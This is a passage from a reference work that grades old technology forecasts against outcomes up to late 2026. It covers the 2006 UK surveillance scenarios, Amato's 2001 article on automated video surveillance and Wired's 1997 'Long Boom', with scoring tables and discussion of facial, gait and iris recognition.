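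Merseyside Police had to ground its trial drone because it had no licence to fly it, and lost the drone in the River Mersey in 2011. Police in London began using drones regularly only after 2016. By June 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, was planning to use more of them, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

Facial recognition also arrived later than predicted, though the details of the prediction were close. Ball and colleagues knew that existing cameras were mounted too high to capture faces well. In their imagined 2016, small cameras in lampposts at eye level allow "the now universal facial recognition systems" to work. In the real 2016, the Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition on a crowd, at the Notting Hill Carnival.

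Cameras did appear on lampposts, about ten years later than in the story. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the police ran a six-month facial recognition pilot in Croydon with cameras temporarily mounted on lampposts and similar structures. Staff watched remotely while officers on the ground stopped people who matched a watchlist. More than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, or one for roughly every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to expand to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. According to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the news digest Crow's Nest, the cameras planned for Oxford Street in December are permanent.

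In the 2006 scenario, guards from a local business association stop Ben and Aaron in the same part of London and scan them with helmet cameras, while police operators supervise through the guards' handheld computers. In November 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against state surveillance, responded to news that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on the street. In this trial, police officers did the scanning themselves.

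Technical limits explain most of the delay. In 2006 software was poor at recognising faces in a moving crowd, and it became good enough only with deep learning in the 2010s. Law played a smaller part. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, but police forces carried on under revised policies. The Home Office did not promise specific laws and an independent watchdog until November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The 2006 complaint by Ball and colleagues that regulators tended to react after organisations had put a technology to use has proved more accurate than most of their scenes.

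### Chips, tags and Gareth's handheld computer

At the imagined shopping centre, scanners in the doorways read radio tags in people's clothes, look up who bought them and change the billboards to suit, so Sara sees an advertisement for her favourite band. The best customers can pay £200 for a chip in the arm, load it with money and pay by having the arm scanned. Neither technology's use came close to what the scenes describe. Clothes shops adopted radio tags to track stock, and a few enthusiasts have had payment chips implanted.

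Something like the billboards existed briefly. The 2010 update describes a motor-oil company's advertising campaign on five main roads into London. Roadside cameras read number plates, and screens displayed each car's registration with the right grade of oil. The vehicle data came indirectly from the government's licensing agency, whose rules forbid using registration numbers for marketing. The agency complained and the company gave up the campaign. Technology wasn't what held personalised billboards back, since they were feasible with equipment already on the roads.

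Shoppers got personal advertising through their phones anyway, and cashless payment through phones and contactless cards. Ball and colleagues partly foresaw this. In one scene, Gareth plugs a handheld computer into his car to find the quickest route. A footnote explains that by 2016 most people have such a device, with wireless internet, telephone and navigation, and that the navigation makes its owner trackable. This accurately describes a smartphone, and they wrote it a few months before Apple announced the iPhone. In other scenes, the police track Ben through his handheld, and shops send messages to customers' devices as they walk past.

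But the researchers did not foresee how many functions the device would take over. Shoppers in the scenes pay with a chip in the arm and receive advertisements through their clothes. Pupils carry a school card, and a private contractor monitors repeat offenders through implants. Radio tags or implants appear in at least five of the thirteen scenes. Each of these technologies came from its own pilot, and the researchers kept its separate hardware when they projected it to 2016. Projecting pilots one at a time makes it hard to see that a single product might replace several of them.

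The phone also explains why life-logging took a different form from the one the researchers expected. They thought that by 2016 many people would record almost everything they did and put it online, often in real time, and that this would be "starting to become mainstream". Very few people record their whole lives, but by 2016 millions were posting photographs, locations and live video every day. The researchers' 2010 update had already called the growth of social networking the most dramatic example of recent years. People who post can choose what to show, which continuous recording would not allow.

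### This reference's grades

The table gives this reference's own grades for thirteen claims, using Arb's scales for correctness and difficulty. The verdicts on identity cards, number plates, drones, facial recognition and interception law follow the sources named above, while those on border control, road charging, implants, billboards and life-logging rest mostly on general knowledge.

| Claim about 2016 | Correct in 2016 | Correct by late 2026 | Difficulty | What happened |
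|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can live normally without an identity card | 0 | 0 | 2 | Abolished, revived, dropped again |
| One private firm runs many countries' borders | 0 | 0 | 4 | Never came |
| Machines check face, iris and fingers at passport control | 1 | 1 | 2 | Face only |
| Everyone gets a full-body scan at customs | 1 | 1 | 2 | Some passengers, before departure |
| Shoppers pay with implanted chips | 0 | 0 | 4 | Cards and phones instead |
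| Tags in clothes choose the advertisements on billboards | 0 | 0 | 3 | Phones instead |
| Number-plate cameras cover the country | 2 | 2 | 2 | Roughly on time |
| Drivers pay by the mile | 0 | 0 | 3 | Announced for electric cars from 2028 |
| Police drones are routine over London | 0 | 1 | 3 | Late |
| Street cameras everywhere recognise faces | 0 | 1 | 3 | Late, and only in some places |
| A new interception law is in place | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passed in 2016 |
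| Police can search almost every database | 1 | 1 | 3 | Many linked, not nearly all |
| Life-logging is becoming mainstream | 1 | 1 | 4 | Selective sharing by phone |

Judged in 2016, the claims scored 8 of 26 possible points (31%), with near misses counted as half right. Only two claims were fully right. Leaving out near misses, that is 2 of 9 (22%), compared with 44% for Arb's three science-fiction writers, who were looking at least three times as far ahead. Giving the claims ten more years raises the score to 10 of 26 (38%).

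The easier claims did much better. The five with a difficulty of 2 scored 6 out of 10 points in 2016, and the eight harder ones scored 2 out of 16. Asimov's and Clarke's predictions didn't show this pattern, and hindsight may have widened the gap here.

The choice of claims also affects the result. The guards who stop Ben wear cameras. The Home Office began a £3 million national rollout of body-worn cameras to police forces in 2007, and by 2016 they were ordinary police equipment. Adding this claim and scoring it as fully correct would raise the 2016 score from 31% to 36%. The misses are also not independent, because the identity card matters in at least four of the scenes and one election result made several of them wrong.

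The failures can be read more charitably, since the researchers wrote the scenes as a warning, and a warning that people act on will look like a wrong forecast. In 2010 the Information Commissioner credited the 2006 report with increasing the interest of Parliament, the media and the public in surveillance, which did become an election issue. But the parties that abolished identity cards had opposed them before the report came out, and the report probably had little to do with the protest against road charging, which was mostly about money and motoring.

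### The four tests

Six of the thirteen predicted things existed at least partly in 2016, and eight did by late 2026, after the arrival of drones and street facial recognition. The other five are the identity card, the private border firm, the payment implants, the billboards and road charging, and none of them failed for technical reasons. Politicians stopped the card and road charging, and no government seems to have wanted to hand its borders to a private firm. The implants and billboards lost to more convenient products, though data rules also played a part with the billboards.

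The predicted dates were generally too early. The network of number-plate cameras was forecast for 2008 and was in place by 2010. The interception law took ten years instead of the predicted three, a pace multiplier of 0.3. Drones were supposed to be in general use six years after the report but were not after ten, so their multiplier is below 0.6. The multiplier for facial recognition on lampposts is about 0.5, and lower for the "universal" system in the scene. The exception is the handheld computer, which most British adults owned well before 2016.

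The order of the predicted events can hardly be tested, because twelve of the thirteen scenes could happen on the same day. Only three of the graded events are dated before 2016 in the text: number-plate cameras in 2008, the interception law in 2009 and drones in 2012. The three did happen in that order, which gives an order score of 100%, but three events would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

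The predictions about surveillance's effects were partly right. The researchers expected power to keep moving from the state to private companies. This mostly did not happen in border control and street policing, and the companies that gained most from watching people were makers of phones and online services, which hardly appear in the scenes. The researchers were right to expect that suspicion would fall unevenly. In their 2016, Yasmin's Asian features trigger alerts at the border and Aaron, who is black, gets extra questioning. Critics of the Croydon cameras likewise warn of racial bias, and cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. The 2016 scenes leave out such errors because all the technology in them works as advertised, although the muddy number plate in the 2006 scenes shows that the researchers knew about them.

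They also underestimated how many people would object. In the scenes, resistance comes from Aaron, who wants to be left alone, and from activists who stick aluminium sheeting to shop entrances to block the scanners. The scenes include nothing like the 1.8 million signatures against road charging or the nearly 3 million against digital ID.

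## Automated video surveillance as forecast in 2001

In MIT Technology Review's *Big Brother Logs On* (2001), the journalist Ivan Amato forecast that computers would watch the video from security cameras, recognise the people in it and judge their behaviour. The article is dated 1 September 2001, ten days before the attacks on New York and Washington. Like Ball and colleagues, who imagined the Joneses five years later, Amato collected pilot projects and expected them to spread. His article has no characters or calendar, so it is less of a story than the Joneses' week, but it joins a dozen inventions into one account of where society was heading.

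Until about 2001, people had to watch surveillance screens or search the recordings themselves. Computers were starting to compare patterns of pixels with stored patterns "associated with criminals or criminal actions". At the Super Bowl in Tampa in January 2001, police photographed fans as they came in and compared their faces with a database of criminals. The system found 19 possible matches, and police arrested nobody. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was starting a $50 million programme to find out whether identifying people from up to 150 metres away was feasible.

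Amato gave no dates for any of this. The closest thing to one is the claim in the article's subtitle that these technologies "could soon put everyone under surveillance".

In *Failed* (2013), IPVM, a trade publication for the video-surveillance industry, judged eight claims quoted from the article. It dismissed six as science fiction, though it added that one company, BRS Labs, claimed to be able to spot suspicious behaviour. It was slightly less harsh about the other two, saying that iris recognition from a hundred metres had led to a much simpler and more limited product, and that shops had some tracking of customers' movements but little more. IPVM was struck that a prestigious magazine could be so wrong "even given a decade".

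The verdicts depend on whether a technology counts as having arrived when it exists in a laboratory, when it is on sale or when it is in wide use. IPVM's readers buy and install cameras, so it looked for products that worked. But several of the claims were about what laboratories could do, and those were already true in 2001. For example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could identify people by the spectrum of their skin if they sat stiffly in a chair for about five seconds.

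IPVM also cut some of Amato's hedges. Amato wrote that the Carnegie Mellon researchers were investigating *whether* they could adapt the skin technique, and that work on facial expressions "could help lead to" a system that scans crowds for homicidal rage. Luu, who refuses to grade statements that something "may" happen, would probably decline to grade the second claim. Still, Amato reported that many observers assumed ubiquitous surveillance would come and asked only what rules would govern it. Most readers would have concluded that these technologies were coming, so it seems fair to grade the claims as forecasts.

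### Suspicious behaviour

The best evidence on behaviour comes from France. A May 2023 law let police and transport operators test software on live camera footage at the 2024 Olympics and other large events. According to the French Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), the software could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, intrusion into forbidden areas, people on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The trial used about 800 cameras, and the law banned facial recognition and other biometrics.

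The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), found that the software was generally good at detecting overcrowding, intrusion and movement in the wrong direction, but very poor at detecting fires and falls. It reported headlights and illuminated signs as fires, and in Cannes it reported a pavement as a fallen person. Of the 270 alerts about abandoned objects on the national railway during the Olympics, 168 were false, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and the railway considered 21 relevant. The software sometimes reported homeless people sitting still as abandoned luggage.

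Correct alerts seldom led to action either. The Paris transport operator RATP received 1,546 intrusion alerts during the Olympics. About a fifth were false, and only 11 were of practical use. At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required sending anyone to the scene. The town's police went to check one weapon alert at the Christmas market and found a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall. The Comité d'évaluation called the system's usefulness "limited but real", and attributed the low number of interventions partly to the exceptional number of police already on the ground.

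The trial was extended and widened despite poor results. It ended in March 2025, but a new law in March 2026 revived it until the end of 2027, according to *Amendement N°CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026). K/Bidi and Faucillon, both members of parliament, persuaded a committee to delete a further extension, but the final RIPOST law extends the trial to 2030. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French group that campaigns against surveillance, reports that the law also widens the trial from large events to buildings and public places that face a particular risk.

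None of the eight detections involves judging a person's intentions. Software that analyses shoppers' gestures for signs of theft comes closer to what Amato described. La Quadrature du Net reports that French shops are still installing it on a massive scale, although the country's highest administrative court and data protection authority have found it illegal.

### Bodies, footsteps, skin and irises

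Amato described a network of video sensors that would measure leg length and waist width and use the numbers as a body fingerprint. A laboratory version existed by 2007, although IPVM still called the idea science fiction in 2013. *Big Brother is watching us all* (Hawksley, 2007) describes a visit to Maryland, where research students used a laptop to measure the reporter's height correctly and record a "gait DNA".

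Gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, has since come to use their build as well, because the outline of a walking person shows both. Researchers test it on footage from ordinary places, including a dataset in *DPAGait* (2026) of 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras and another, called GREW, of 26,000 people. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports that on GREW, two methods from 2019 and 2020 identified the right person on the first guess 46% and 44% of the time. That is far better than chance but far too unreliable to act on alone. Newer methods do better, but *GaitFace* (2026) found that current ones still work poorly at long distance. A Chinese company, Watrix, began selling gait recognition to police in about 2018, but the technology is not in wide use.

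The claim about irises has proved much less accurate. Amato reported that the company Sarnoff was working on a camera that could identify people by their irises from a hundred metres away. Many national identity schemes now use iris recognition, but *Segmentation-Aware and Adaptive Iris Recognition* (2020) points out that people have to stop and stare into a nearby sensor. Research on longer distances has reached only a few metres. *Unconstrained Biometric Recognition* (2020) describes attempts at 4 to 8 metres, and the "long distance" images in *A Prior Embedding-Driven Architecture for Long Distance Blind Iris Recognition* (2024) come from a sensor with a range of 3 metres.

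The obstacle is optical, so better software can't do much about it. An iris is about a centimetre wide, and the experimental camera in *All-in-Focus Iris Camera With a Great Capture Volume* (2020) follows a standard of 200 pixels across it, so each pixel covers a twentieth of a millimetre. The camera uses a focal length of up to 350 millimetres to work at 5 metres. At 100 metres, with the same sensor, it would need a focal length of 7 metres. The lens would also have to be roughly a metre wide, because diffraction in a narrower one would blur such fine detail.

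The skin spectrum and the "smart floors" that recognise footsteps were never used outside the laboratory. Face recognition made them unnecessary because it works with ordinary cameras, much as the phone made the Joneses' implants unnecessary. Researchers have also recognised faces from beyond DARPA's 150 metres. *Multi-Modal Human Authentication Using Silhouettes, Gait and RGB* (2022) describes a method that restores faces blurred by the air, with satisfactory results at 300 and 650 metres. American researchers have also built FarSight, which combines face, gait and body shape, according to *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026).

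### Reading emotions

Two of the eight claims concern facial expressions. IBM was selling software called BlueEyes that recorded shoppers' expressions and eye movements, and Carnegie Mellon researchers were teaching computers to recognise expressions from details such as wrinkles and the distance between the eyes. IPVM called the Carnegie Mellon claim science fiction in 2013. That was too harsh, because companies were already selling expression-reading software to market researchers.

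The weak step is inferring a feeling from an expression, and then an intention from the feeling. People scowl when they are concentrating and smile when they are nervous, so software can classify an expression correctly and be wrong about the person. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover shops or streets.

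The last claim was about a system that could scan collective human activity for anything from stress-prone behaviour and sexual harassment to "daydreaming at the wheel" and homicidal rage. Nobody has built a system that detects all of these, but new cars in the European Union must now warn drowsy drivers, which is close to detecting daydreaming.

### The eight claims regraded

The grades in the table are this reference's own. A technology scores 2 if it is in wide use, 1 if a working product exists but is limited or uncommon, and 0 if it has not left the laboratory. The grades for emotion recognition, skin and floors are based mostly on general knowledge.

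| Claim | IPVM in 2013 | Stage by late 2026 | Correct in 2013 | Correct by late 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software spots suspicious behaviour | Science fiction | Sold; on trial in public places | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Skin spectrum identifies people | Science fiction | Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Body measurements identify people | Science fiction | Sold, within gait recognition | 0 | 1 | 3 |
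| Floors identify people by footsteps | Science fiction | Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cameras read irises from 100 metres | Far more limited | A few metres only | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shops record expressions and eye movements | Little beyond movement | Sold | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Software reads emotions from faces | Science fiction | Sold, for expressions only | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One system scans crowds for everything from stress to rage | Science fiction | Does not exist | 0 | 0 | 5 |

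The score rises from 2 of 16 points (13%) in 2013 to 4 of 16 (25%) in 2026. It would be 31% if the use of gesture software in French shops counted as wide use.

The accuracy of the article as a whole has improved more since 2013 than that of the eight claims alone. Amato also expected a camera network to track vehicles across nearly all of Britain, rescuers to find people through their phones, fingerprints and faces to replace passwords, and police to scan the streets for wanted faces. The first two predictions had come true by 2013. The other two are now partly true, since people unlock phones with their faces but still have passwords, and police in London and elsewhere use live facial recognition. With these four claims included, the article's accuracy score is 25% for 2013 and 42% for 2026. IPVM may have left them out because some have little to do with cameras, but the omission made the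 forecast look worse.

### Why the software came late

In 2001 programmers mostly chose in advance which features a computer should look for, such as leg length. They wrote code to measure the feature in an image, compare the result with stored values and raise an alarm if the two were close enough. This worked when the person stood still in good light. On a street, a coat can hide the waist, a shadow can look like a leg, and a leg can seem shorter from another angle. Programmers could add a rule for each problem, but new problems kept appearing. Some systems learned from data, including the neural network that Carnegie Mellon used to link facial movements to expressions, but people still chose most of the measurements that network received.

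Deep learning replaced hand-chosen features with learned ones. Training adjusts millions of values in a many-layered network until its answers match a large set of labelled examples, and the network learns features that still work when light, angle and clothing change. In 2012 such a network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers had applied deep learning to gait by 2016, the date of a method cited in *GaitAdapt* (2025).

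IPVM published its verdict less than a year after that contest, which was nearly the worst time to extrapolate from past progress. It noted that computers had become about a hundred times more powerful since 2001 and that the problems were still "mostly out of reach", though it expected this to change eventually. The lack of progress was good evidence that faster computers would not be enough without a better method. Governments also had far more money and motive for surveillance after the attacks of 11 September, and the software still took more than a decade, which is further evidence that the delay was technical.

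The Comité d'évaluation found that the software in the French trial did worse in conditions missing from its training images, such as bad weather, unusual lighting or station furniture. It also did worse when cameras were high up or far away.

### When a late arrival is a miss

IPVM read "soon" as about ten years, which is reasonable for an article about prototypes. With Mullins's 30% margin, the deadline would be 2014. None of the technologies that arrived after 2013 met it. If the French trial in 2024 counts as the arrival of behaviour detection in public places, its pace multiplier is 10/23, or 0.43. The multiplier is 0.59 for gait recognition, which was on sale in 2018, and below 0.4 for iris recognition at a hundred metres.

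A forecast with a date should count as a miss on timing if the technology hasn't arrived by that date plus a margin fixed beforehand, though it can still earn credit if the technology arrives later. When the author gives no date, the grader has to choose one from the wording before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise a critic could grade the forecast as of 2013 and an admirer as of 2026, and each could defend a different verdict on the same text. A grader who extends the deadline should also lower the difficulty score, because many plausible technologies arrive eventually.

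A forecast that names a method should also count as wrong if a different method does the job. Systems came to recognise people at a distance by their faces, so the forecasts about skin and floors are still wrong, and an investor who had backed either method in 2001 would have lost the money.

Amato presented reading people's intentions as the step after identifying them, and identification did come first. But one pair of developments is too few to judge how well the forecast predicted the order of events.

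The article was more accurate about effects. It quoted John Woodward, a former CIA officer, on "function creep", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another. France's Olympic trial has expanded in a similar way, from a single season of events to a programme that runs until 2030. *Creepy Functions* (2001), the editor's letter in the same issue of MIT Technology Review, urged readers to settle the rules for surveillance soon, before governments and companies did. The forecast was ten or fifteen years early, which was costly for an investor but gave legislators time to prepare. Even so, France passed its law on algorithmic video only after towns and transport operators had begun using the software without a clear legal basis.

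## Wired's 1997 history of the years to 2020

In July 1997 the technology magazine *Wired* published "The Long Boom", a cover story by Peter Schwartz, a futurist and consultant, and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine. It was written as a history of the years 1980 to 2020. Unlike Amato, Schwartz and Leyden dated their predictions, from the acceptance of electronic cash in about 1998 to a landing on Mars in 2020. They expected technological change and growing openness between countries to bring 25 years of prosperity. A sidebar, now better known than the story, listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could end the boom.

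### One scenario where planners would write four

Schwartz ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell from 1982 to 1986, according to the Long Now Foundation, and then co-founded a consultancy, Global Business Network. Pierre Wack had built up the method at Shell in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) separates "predetermined elements" from uncertainties. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will reach the foothills within two days and the cities downstream some days later, so the flood can be predicted.

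An early exercise at Shell's French company produced four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Wack thought there were seldom enough predetermined elements to justify a single forecast.

*Wired* printed only one scenario. A futures practitioner writing in the online magazine The Good Men Project objects that scenarios should come in sets of three or four, and that publishing one alone turns it into a forecast. In 2001, a commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter who said they had worked with both authors called *Wired*'s scenario "the happy scenario of the set, blown out of proportion".

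Schwartz and Leyden called the story "by no means an outright prediction" in a disclaimer quoted in the MetaFilter thread. But they also wrote that much of the technology was already in motion and "almost inevitably will appear", and that the real challenges were political. In Wack's terms, they treated the technology as already determined and the politics as still open. So it is fair to grade their claims about technology as forecasts, while their claims about Russia or China deserve more leniency.

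### Doubling the world economy every twelve years

The central economic claim was that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. If g is the annual growth rate, this requires

(1 + g)¹² = 2, so g = 2^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 5.9%.

The world economy grew by an average of about 3.75% a year from 1998 to 2019, according to International Monetary Fund figures in DBnomics' *World* dataset. At that rate it takes about 19 years to double, a pace multiplier of 0.64. Over those 22 years the economy grew to about 2.2 times its original size, compared with 3.6 times at the forecast rate. Annual growth never reached 5.9%, peaking at 5.6% in 2007. In 2020, the last year of the story, the economy shrank by about 3%.

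The authors were right that growth would rise above its 1980 to 1997 average of 3.1% a year. But their forecast missed the later average by 2.2 percentage points, while assuming that the old rate would continue would have missed it by about 0.6. They had lowered the figure by 1999, when they published a book version with a third author, Joel Hyatt. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, a favourable review, quotes growth of "between 4% and 6%". Growth was in that range in 8 of the 22 years.

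A trend line would also have improved the population figure. In the story, 11 billion people watch the Mars landing in 2020, when the world's real population was about 7.8 billion.

### Twelve dated claims

Later commentators quoted the claims in the next table, often to mock them, so the selection is probably biased against the authors. The grades are this reference's own, on Arb's scales. "On time" allows a delay of up to 30% of the forecast period, as in Mullins's study. The outcomes for the chip and home voting come from sources discussed below, and the others mostly from general knowledge.

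| Claim | Forecast year | What happened | Correct on time | Correct by late 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic cash gains acceptance | 1998 | Phone payments spread in the 2010s | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The US government's deficit disappears | 2000 | Surpluses from 1998 to 2001 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| US welfare rolls fall by more than half | 2002 | They did | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Videophones catch on | 2005 | Available by 2006, common from about 2010 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
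| Animals supply organs for people | 2005 | First gene-edited pig heart in a patient in 2022 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Americans vote electronically from home | 2008 | Only some voters, mostly abroad | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hydrogen cars go thousands of miles without refuelling | 2010 | A few models, with ranges of a few hundred miles | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intel builds a billion-transistor chip | 2010 | 2005 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
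| Quantum computing takes over from microprocessors | Soon after 2010 | Microprocessors kept improving | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gene therapy for cancer is perfected | 2012 | First US approval in 2017, for a leukaemia | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Microscopic machines repair cells | 2018 | Never came | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| People land on Mars | 2020 | Not yet | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The claims score 7 of 24 points (29%) on time and 13 (54%) by late 2026. The four hardest claims score no points by either deadline. Excluding one near miss, 3 of 11 claims (27%) came true on time. That is below the 44% Arb found for science-fiction writers, but the predictions Arb graded seldom had dates, so it could seldom mark them wrong for being late.

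Critics have been careless both in crediting these claims and in faulting them. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022), a *New Statesman* article, says the first iPhone fulfilled the videophone forecast in 2007, but that phone could not make video calls. Dunn's judgment about the chip is better supported, since Intel built it five years before the forecast date.

The blog Slope of Hope concluded in 2019 that the article had got nothing right except its list of things that could go wrong. But the same post mentions that the Clinton administration ran a surplus. It also says there were still no quantum computers, although IBM had let the public use a small one online since 2016. The forecast was still wrong, because quantum computers were nowhere near replacing microprocessors.

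The prediction of home voting was at best nearly right. A contributor to the Straight Dope Message Board's *DopeZine vol. 1*, a 2022 collection of essays on the article, found that 31 states and the District of Columbia allow electronic voting in some circumstances. Most offer it only to military and overseas voters. A 2009 law required states to send those voters their ballots electronically, but each state decides whether voters can return them that way.

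Several of the wrong claims depend on one another. In the story, carmakers rush to convert to hydrogen, so the oil market collapses by 2008 and some Middle Eastern monarchies and religious regimes begin to topple. The price of oil peaked in July 2008 and fell by about three quarters by December, but the financial crisis caused the fall, and the price soon recovered. A lenient grader could count the collapse as a hit, since the year and direction are right, but it would be a lucky match.

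### The spoilers become a prophecy

The sidebar lists a new cold war between the US and China, technology that fails to raise productivity, a kleptocratic or aggressively nationalist Russia, and a halt to European integration. The other six are climate change that disrupts the food supply, rising crime and terrorism, a wave of cancer caused by pollution, soaring energy prices, a plague, and a cultural backlash.

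In November 2021 a Twitter user posted the magazine's cover next to a cropped image of the list. Other users called it "scary accurate", and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that the list was authentic. The pandemic was an obvious reason for the interest, since one of the spoilers was a plague. Slope of Hope had quoted six of the spoilers in 2019 as having mostly come true, but not the plague.

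Readers disagree about how many of the ten happened. The writer in The Good Men Project counts about half, perhaps more. Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, a blog post, ticks off seven. Open Culture's *In 1997, Wired Magazine Predicts 10 Things That Could Go Wrong* (2021) finds that all ten seem to have come to pass to some degree, and Leyden agrees. The count depends mainly on how much of each sentence the reader holds the authors to:

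| Spoiler | Did the gist come true? | Did the full wording? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China cold war, "bordering on a hot one" | Yes | Partly | Deep rivalry, but seldom close to war |
| New technologies are a bust | Partly | No | Weaker productivity gains than hoped |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Yes | Yes | Invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 |
| European integration stops, and east and west fail to reunite | Partly | No | Britain left, but much of eastern Europe joined |
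| Climate change disrupts food supply and causes famines | Yes | Partly | Warming has hurt harvests, but wars caused most famines |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Yes | No | Terrorism rose after 2001, but crime fell in many rich countries |
| Pollution causes a cancer wave that overwhelms hospitals | No | No | No such wave |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Yes | No | Price shocks came, but so did solar and wind power |
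| A plague kills more than 200 million people | Yes | No | Covid had killed about 15 million by 2022 |
| A backlash stops progress dead | Partly | No | There was a backlash, but progress did not stop |

By these grades, which are also this reference's own, six spoilers came true in gist and one in full. The one that came true in full was easier to fulfill than it looks, because Russia could go wrong in either of two ways.

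### What credit an undated warning deserves

The sidebar's risks have no dates, so the number of hits can only grow. Nobody can mark "an uncontrollable plague" as wrong, because it may still happen. A reader in 2000 would have found few hits, and each crisis since then has added to the total. Going by the wording, the natural deadline is 2020, when the story ends. That deadline excludes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and all but the first year of the pandemic.

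Some of the risks were also common. The twentieth century had three major influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 1997 and 2020 is about 50%. Listing a pandemic therefore took little foresight, and the specific prediction, 200 million deaths, was too high by more than a factor of ten.

The article also described conflicting outcomes on several questions. In the main story, Russia has a solid economy by about 2005, the oil price collapses, and by 2010 China is generally thought to be on a path to democracy. In the sidebar, Russia is a kleptocracy, the oil price soars, and China is in a cold war with America. Admirers could have found a sentence to quote after almost any outcome. A fair grader has to ask which version the authors thought more likely, and they gave nearly all their space to the optimistic one.

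Their optimism even puts a rough ceiling on the probabilities they could have had in mind. Suppose they thought the boom more likely than not, that any one spoiler would end it, and that the ten were independent. The chance that none happens is then at least 50%, so the average chance of each can be no more than about

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

If the authors had given each spoiler a 7% chance and six had happened, their Brier score would have been about 0.52, twice as bad as always saying 50%. On this reading, the sidebar's success is evidence that they badly underestimated the risks. The assumptions are crude, since a Russian kleptocracy and an energy shock tend to occur together, and the authors may not have thought that every spoiler would be fatal. But without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether they foresaw these events or just mentioned them.

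In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf also complains that the article does not dwell on the spoilers, assess how likely they were or discuss how to avoid them. He compares the sidebar to a passing remark, in an 11,000-word description of a picnic, that it might rain.

Undated warnings can be useful when they come with something to watch for. *Planning for Multiple Futures* (O'Keefe, 2000), a review of Schwartz's book on scenario planning, retells an example from Schwartz's time at Shell. His team wanted to know whether Soviet gas might flood the market, and identified a few obscure politicians, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise would signal an opening to the West. When Gorbachev began to rise, Shell took it as a sign of change and avoided some disastrous investments. The story comes from Schwartz and may be embellished, but a warning like this gives a company a reason to act before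 the event. The sidebar named dangers without describing their early signs, so it deserves a little credit for picking relevant risks but none for predicting them.

### The authors' defence

Leyden has defended the article in two ways that are hard to combine. Reinvent's *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, a page on his website, describes the story as "not a flat out prediction", meant partly to inspire people who were building new technology. The same page says the story foretold how the digital revolution and globalisation would grow by 2020, which they "mostly did". The story's accuracy would not matter if it were only meant to inspire, but if it is credited with largely coming true, its misses should count too.

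In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes, Leyden cites as further evidence that internet users grew from 25 million to 4 billion, China's economy from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000. He admits that the authors expected more progress on climate change and people on Mars by 2020. He writes that all ten spoilers appeared in some form but "still did not stop the overarching story".

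The article was right about the growth of the internet and of China, which people who mock it tend to overlook. But Leyden chose these measures afterwards. The article's own measure was the growth of the world economy, which fell well short of its forecast. Leyden's point about the spoilers also weakens the sidebar, because if all ten happened and the boom continued, its list was wrong about what could end the boom.

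Karpf's main objection is that people who reinterpret their predictions as correct can't learn from them. Leyden has since written another optimistic story, covering 2025 to 2050, with a new list of ten spoilers. According to Socrates (2026), Leyden is now turning it into a book, *The Great Progression*.

Schwartz's defence is more modest. In a video described in Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), he says getting everything right is "almost impossible" and recommends testing decisions against several scenarios to avoid being badly wrong whichever one occurs. That is good advice for a company, but most readers of *Wired* saw one scenario in detail and the alternatives in ten short paragraphs.

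### Arrival, timing, order and effects

By late 2026, five of the twelve claims had fully come true and three more had partly come true. The claims that failed were mostly about more radical technologies, such as atom-by-atom construction, while familiar ones such as video calls arrived.

Eight of the 12 claims had not come true by their deadlines. The pace multiplier is about 0.6 for videophones, 0.75 for gene therapy and 0.3 for animal organs. The billion-transistor chip came early, with a multiplier of 1.6, and was the claim best supported by a trend, Moore's law.

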